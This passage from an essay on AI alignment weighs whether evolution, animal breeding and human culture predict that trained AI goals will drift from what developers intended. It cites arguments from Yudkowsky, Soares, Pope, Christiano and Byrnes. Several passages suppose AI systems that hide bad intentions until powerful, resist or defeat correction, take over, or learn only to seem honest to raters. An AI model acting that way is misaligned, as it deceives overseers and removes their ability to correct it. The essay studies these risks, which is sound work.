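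Rob Bensinger, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, agrees that developers have many tools that natural selection lacked, but doubts that these will be enough if companies race to build superintelligence. He thinks evolution illustrates how shallow fixes can be easy to find, look convincing and then fail under pressure. For example, researchers may work hard to make a model behave well, then find that it misbehaves as soon as users switch to Portuguese.

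That is an example of a shallow fix, but also of a fault that comes to light quickly. If a fault appears once in every 10,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations will miss it about 90% of the time, but a product with a million conversations a day will show it about 100 times a day. Widespread use is therefore very good at exposing rare faults, as long as each one does limited damage and somebody recognises it.

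Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, expect AI to become safer through trial and error, as cars and planes did. They point out that OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 without anyone discovering a general solution to alignment. The company released models, saw what went wrong and fixed it in later versions. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this method fails once an AI is powerful enough to defeat any attempt to correct it. From then on, they think, a solution to alignment must work the first time.

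Barnett and colleagues answer that there is a wide range between a powerless system and one that can take over the world. Microsoft, for instance, would be hard to shut down but couldn't conquer anybody. AIs in this range could resist correction only in some circumstances, and people would learn from what happened. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a gradual increase in AI power to raising dragons, which will roast you once they are fully grown, however slowly they grow. That comparison assumes the dragons hide their intentions until then. A gradual increase in power helps much more if AIs with bad goals act on them too early and fail than if they wait.

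### Breeding for friendliness

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, thinks animal breeding is a better comparison than natural selection, because a breeder chooses deliberately. If people were bred to be friendly and willing to accept correction, he thinks they would quite likely stay that way across the range of things people do now. If the smartest of the friendly people ran the programme carefully and continuously, he thinks it might keep working until people's abilities were very far beyond today's.

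The best-known experiment on breeding for friendliness began in Siberia in 1959. The geneticist Dmitry Belyaev and his colleague Lyudmila Trut tested young silver foxes by offering them food and trying to stroke them. They bred from the tamest, typically about 20% of the females and no more than 5% of the males. The foxes had little contact with people, so they had little chance to learn tameness. Trut (1999) reported that by the tenth generation, 18% of the pups were eager for human company, whimpering for attention and licking the experimenters. After about forty years, the figure was 70% to 80%.

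Brian Hare and colleagues (2005) found that tame fox pups could follow a person's pointing finger to hidden food as well as puppies could, although nobody had selected the foxes for this skill. Selecting for friendliness therefore produced more than good behaviour in the original test, as Christiano's argument requires.

However, the foxes had a head start, because their ancestors had been bred for decades on Canadian fur farms (Lord et al., 2019). More importantly, the experiment tested friendliness only in animals that people could easily control. A tame fox doesn't acquire new powers or invent anything, and is very unlikely to work out that pretending to be tame would let it breed. Dogs have been bred for thousands of years and are friendly enough to live with children, but by one official estimate from the early 2000s they still bit about 4.5 million Americans a year. People tolerate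 this in dogs, but similar lapses might be intolerable in something much more capable than its owner.

Breeders also get whatever raises the score they select on. A farmer who breeds from the hens that lay the most eggs may be choosing hens that do well by pecking their neighbours. William Muir (1996) instead housed families of hens together and selected whole families by how well the group did. Within a few generations, the annual death rate in the cages fell from 68% to about 9%. Breeding could produce peaceful hens, but only if the breeder chose a measure that bullying would lower.

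A member of staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes a similar point with tigers, which are bright orange because deer and many other prey can't tell orange from green. Selection made tigers hard for their prey to see but did not constrain how they look to anyone else. He expects AI training to leave many traits unconstrained in the same way, and thinks the surprises will be worse than in breeding, because a breeder starts with a familiar animal that can change only so far. A critic replied that neural networks tend to learn the simplest rule that fits their training data, so they are less likely to have bizarre hidden traits than this suggests. Developers can also supply billions of examples of what they want, which no dog breeder can. Both think the result depends on whether developers know which examples to choose.

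Christiano's carefully supervised breeding programme also resembles a plan that MacAskill favours, in which people align an AI slightly more capable than themselves, then work with it to align the next, and so on. Errors could build up. If each step had a 95% chance of preserving friendliness, the chance of preserving it through ten steps would be about 60%. At 99% per step, it would be about 90%. These calculations assume that nobody goes back to correct a bad step, but the breeders in Christiano's example would try to do so.

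### One genome, billions of parameters

Breeding and natural selection accept or reject whole animals. Gradient descent, the usual method of training an AI, calculates how a tiny change to each parameter would affect the system's error, then adjusts all the parameters to reduce that error. Barnett and colleagues think this difference undermines the comparison with evolution.

The human genome has about three billion letters, which can hold at most six billion bits of information. An adult brain has roughly a hundred trillion connections, or more than 16,000 for every bit. Genes can't specify most of these connections individually, so they build a brain that learns for itself. Natural selection resembles designing a training method more than training a network. Barnett and colleagues say the results of such a process are unsurprisingly hard to predict from its objective, and that this tells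 us little about training a network directly.

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, similarly distinguishes white-box optimisation, which can use the system's internal details, from black-box optimisation, which can't. He thinks white-box optimisation gives better control even if the person using it has no idea how the system works. If he is right, gradient descent should give at least as much control as Belyaev had.

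Barnett and colleagues think a human upbringing is a closer parallel to AI training than evolution is, because learning changes the brain's connections directly. Someone who grows up in a culture that condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too, so in this case "you do get what you train for". But the example is less reassuring than it seems, because some merchants in late medieval Europe, where the Church condemned such lending, found a substitute that kept to the letter of the rule. They combined three contracts, each lawful on its own, that together paid an investor a fixed return.

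Precise adjustment also can't ensure that an agent learns the intended goal when the training data fit another goal equally well. Gradient descent could change every parameter in the CoinRun agent, but nothing in the training data favoured the coin over the end of the level until the researchers separated the two. Precise adjustment makes a known fault much easier to repair than natural selection could, but it doesn't prevent the fault or reveal it.

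### Why human abilities jumped

Humans went from stone tools to Moon landings in a tiny fraction of evolutionary time. Soares expects a similar jump in AI, which he calls a "sharp left turn", where a system's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields but the good behaviour it learned in training does not. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the human jump had a cause that AI development lacks.

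On Pope's account, most animals learn a great deal during their lives, but almost all of it is lost when they die, and only their genes carry over. Human culture changed this by letting people pass on some of what they had learned. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives them, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than genes do. This assumes that an adjustment in a brain is worth at least as much as a generation of selection, which Pope considers likely.

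AI developers don't waste learning on this scale. They spend most of their computing power on training one large model, so they have no similar reserve of wasted learning to draw on. Pope says that to repeat the human jump by the same mechanism, a developer would have to build a learning process whose objective omits human wishes, give it billions of times more optimisation than the process that built it, and let it run unsupervised. He accepts that AI could still advance very quickly, for example if AIs began to do AI research, but he thinks we should study that possibility directly instead of inferring it from evolution.

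Pope makes a related argument about desires. Each of us learned from birth in modern surroundings, rather than being trained as a hunter-gatherer and then moved into them. In his terms, ancestral and modern humans are therefore separate training runs, and it isn't surprising that they behave differently. This fairly describes two generations ten thousand years apart, but new technology also changes how adults behave. Millions of American women who had grown up without the pill began taking it within a few years of 1960. Pope could reply that people keep learning all their lives, but then the parallel would hold for any AI that keeps learning after its release.

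Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, objects that Pope's conditions are stricter than necessary. He argues that an inner process can escape control if it is better at what matters than whatever is supposed to restrain it, even without billions of times more optimisation and even if nobody created it deliberately. He also thinks evolution must be some evidence. If people had turned out to be conscious fitness maximisers whose civilisation advanced slowly over millions of years, that would have been reassuring, so the opposite result should be at least a little worrying.

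Pope replied that he had listed the conditions for repeating the human mechanism, not every way an AI could go wrong. He also thinks humans were almost certain to diverge whether or not optimised minds have a general tendency to do so, in which case human divergence can't be evidence of that tendency. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the tendency exists, and that if it does, humans were certain to diverge. If humans were also certain to diverge without the tendency, learning that they did leaves the estimate at 50%. If their chance of diverging without it was 80%, the estimate rises to about 56%, and if that chance was 20%, it rises to about 83%.

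Pope is probably close to the truth about desires. Our ancestors had no concept of fitness and too few children to learn from, so they were very likely to end up desiring proxies, whether or not other optimised minds do. His account of the jump in abilities is less secure. Jan Kulveit, another AI researcher, points out that animals have many ways besides genes to pass on what they have gained, such as teaching their young and building dams. Monkeys also have nerve cells that respond both when they perform an action and when they see it performed, which should help them imitate their parents. If animals could already pass on so much, it is odd that such a large advantage went unused for so long. Kulveit suggests that culture instead started a second evolutionary process, among ideas, which led to the use of things like fire, language and trade.

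One reader answered that these other channels carry far less than speech. Kulveit mainly argues that we don't understand what happened well enough to rule out something similar in AI, though he is also sceptical of strong conclusions in the other direction.

### The designer who went away

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, reviews this exchange and agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training. He proposes a different comparison, in which a minor goddess called Ev designed humans 100,000 years ago and wanted them to have high fitness. She gave them brains that learn during life, and inborn drives such as a dislike of pain and a liking for sweetness. She tested them in Africa, where they did well, and then left them alone until today. Ev stands for the programmers, the drives for the rewards they choose, and a human lifetime of learning for an AI's training.

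People now explore imaginary landscapes in video games and take Ozempic because they dislike the hunger they evolved to feel. Other species have also faced conditions they didn't evolve for, mostly when the climate changed or a competitor arrived, but people created their new surroundings themselves and are still changing them.

The story answers part of MacAskill's objection, because Ev had a goal and tested her design but was still surprised. However, Byrnes simply stipulates her surprise. He considers the objection that a cleverer designer would have foreseen much of this, and he hopes that developers will do better. But he expects some to be careless, and thinks it will be hard to predict what an AI will do with options nobody has imagined.

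Byrnes treats supervision as a bigger difference than testing. Tests before release can't give much confidence about a system that will keep having new ideas for years. But developers can stay involved after release, whereas Ev was away for 100,000 years. If people take part in every step, they can say what they want each time a new option appears. Byrnes expects this arrangement to end when AIs can generate ideas, judge them and build on them without help. He is mostly pessimistic about what would follow, though he says he is quite uncertain.

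Evolution also never made people want fitness itself. Byrnes describes an optimistic view, held by Pope and by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, that developers can do better because it is usually easier to know what people want than to achieve it. For example, someone with no idea how to make a plague can still be firmly against making one.

The most important difference may be that early humans had no concept of fitness, so they couldn't desire it, whereas language models learn from human writing what honesty and harm are before developers start to train their behaviour. Understanding a goal isn't the same as wanting it, as biologists who use contraception show. But people acquired the concept of fitness long after selection had formed their desires, while an AI can have the relevant concept as its preferences form. Training could make it want to be honest, or only to seem honest to the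 people who rate its answers. We can't tell from the human case which is more likely.

### Four conditions

None of these differences shows that an AI can't diverge from what its training selected for. They do show that being the product of optimisation isn't enough. An agent's desires can be expected to come apart from their original functions if four conditions hold together:

1. The agent wants a proxy, not the function itself.
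2. Its options expand beyond those on which its desires were formed.
3. Correction is slower than that expansion.
4. None of its other desires blocks the substitute.

| Agent | Wants a proxy | Options expand | Correction too slow | Nothing blocks the substitute | What to expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Yes | Yes, mostly through their own inventions | Yes for genes; less so for habits and laws | Sometimes | Large gaps for some desires, small ones for others |
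| Trapped animals | Yes | Yes, through outside changes | Depends on the species | Usually | Harm until the population adapts or dies out |
| Bred animals | Yes | Hardly, as people control their surroundings | No, the breeder can correct each generation | Varies | Little divergence in traits the breeder measures |
| Deployed AI models | Sometimes | Yes, as people give them new tools and tasks | Not usually, for faults that people notice | Sometimes | Frequent faults, many of them repairable |
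| Hypothetical AI beyond correction | Unknown | Yes, possibly very fast | Yes | Unknown | Severe divergence if it wants a proxy and nothing blocks the substitute |

The third condition is a matter of degree. Suppose new inventions add 1 unit to the gap between desire and function every decade, and correction then removes a fifth of the whole gap. The gap grows at first but never exceeds 5 units, because at that size correction removes as much as the inventions add. If correction removes four-fifths each decade, the limit is 1.25 units. For the gap to widen without limit, inventions must add more each decade than they did the decade before, or correction must keep weakening.

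Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to invent quickly and resist correction. In that case the outcome depends entirely on the first and fourth conditions, the two unknown entries in the table's last row. An AI that wanted what its developers intended would not need correcting, however many options it had. One that wanted a proxy might still be safe if it also cared enough about people to refuse any substitute that harmed them. Developers would have to ensure one or the other while they could still retrain the AI.
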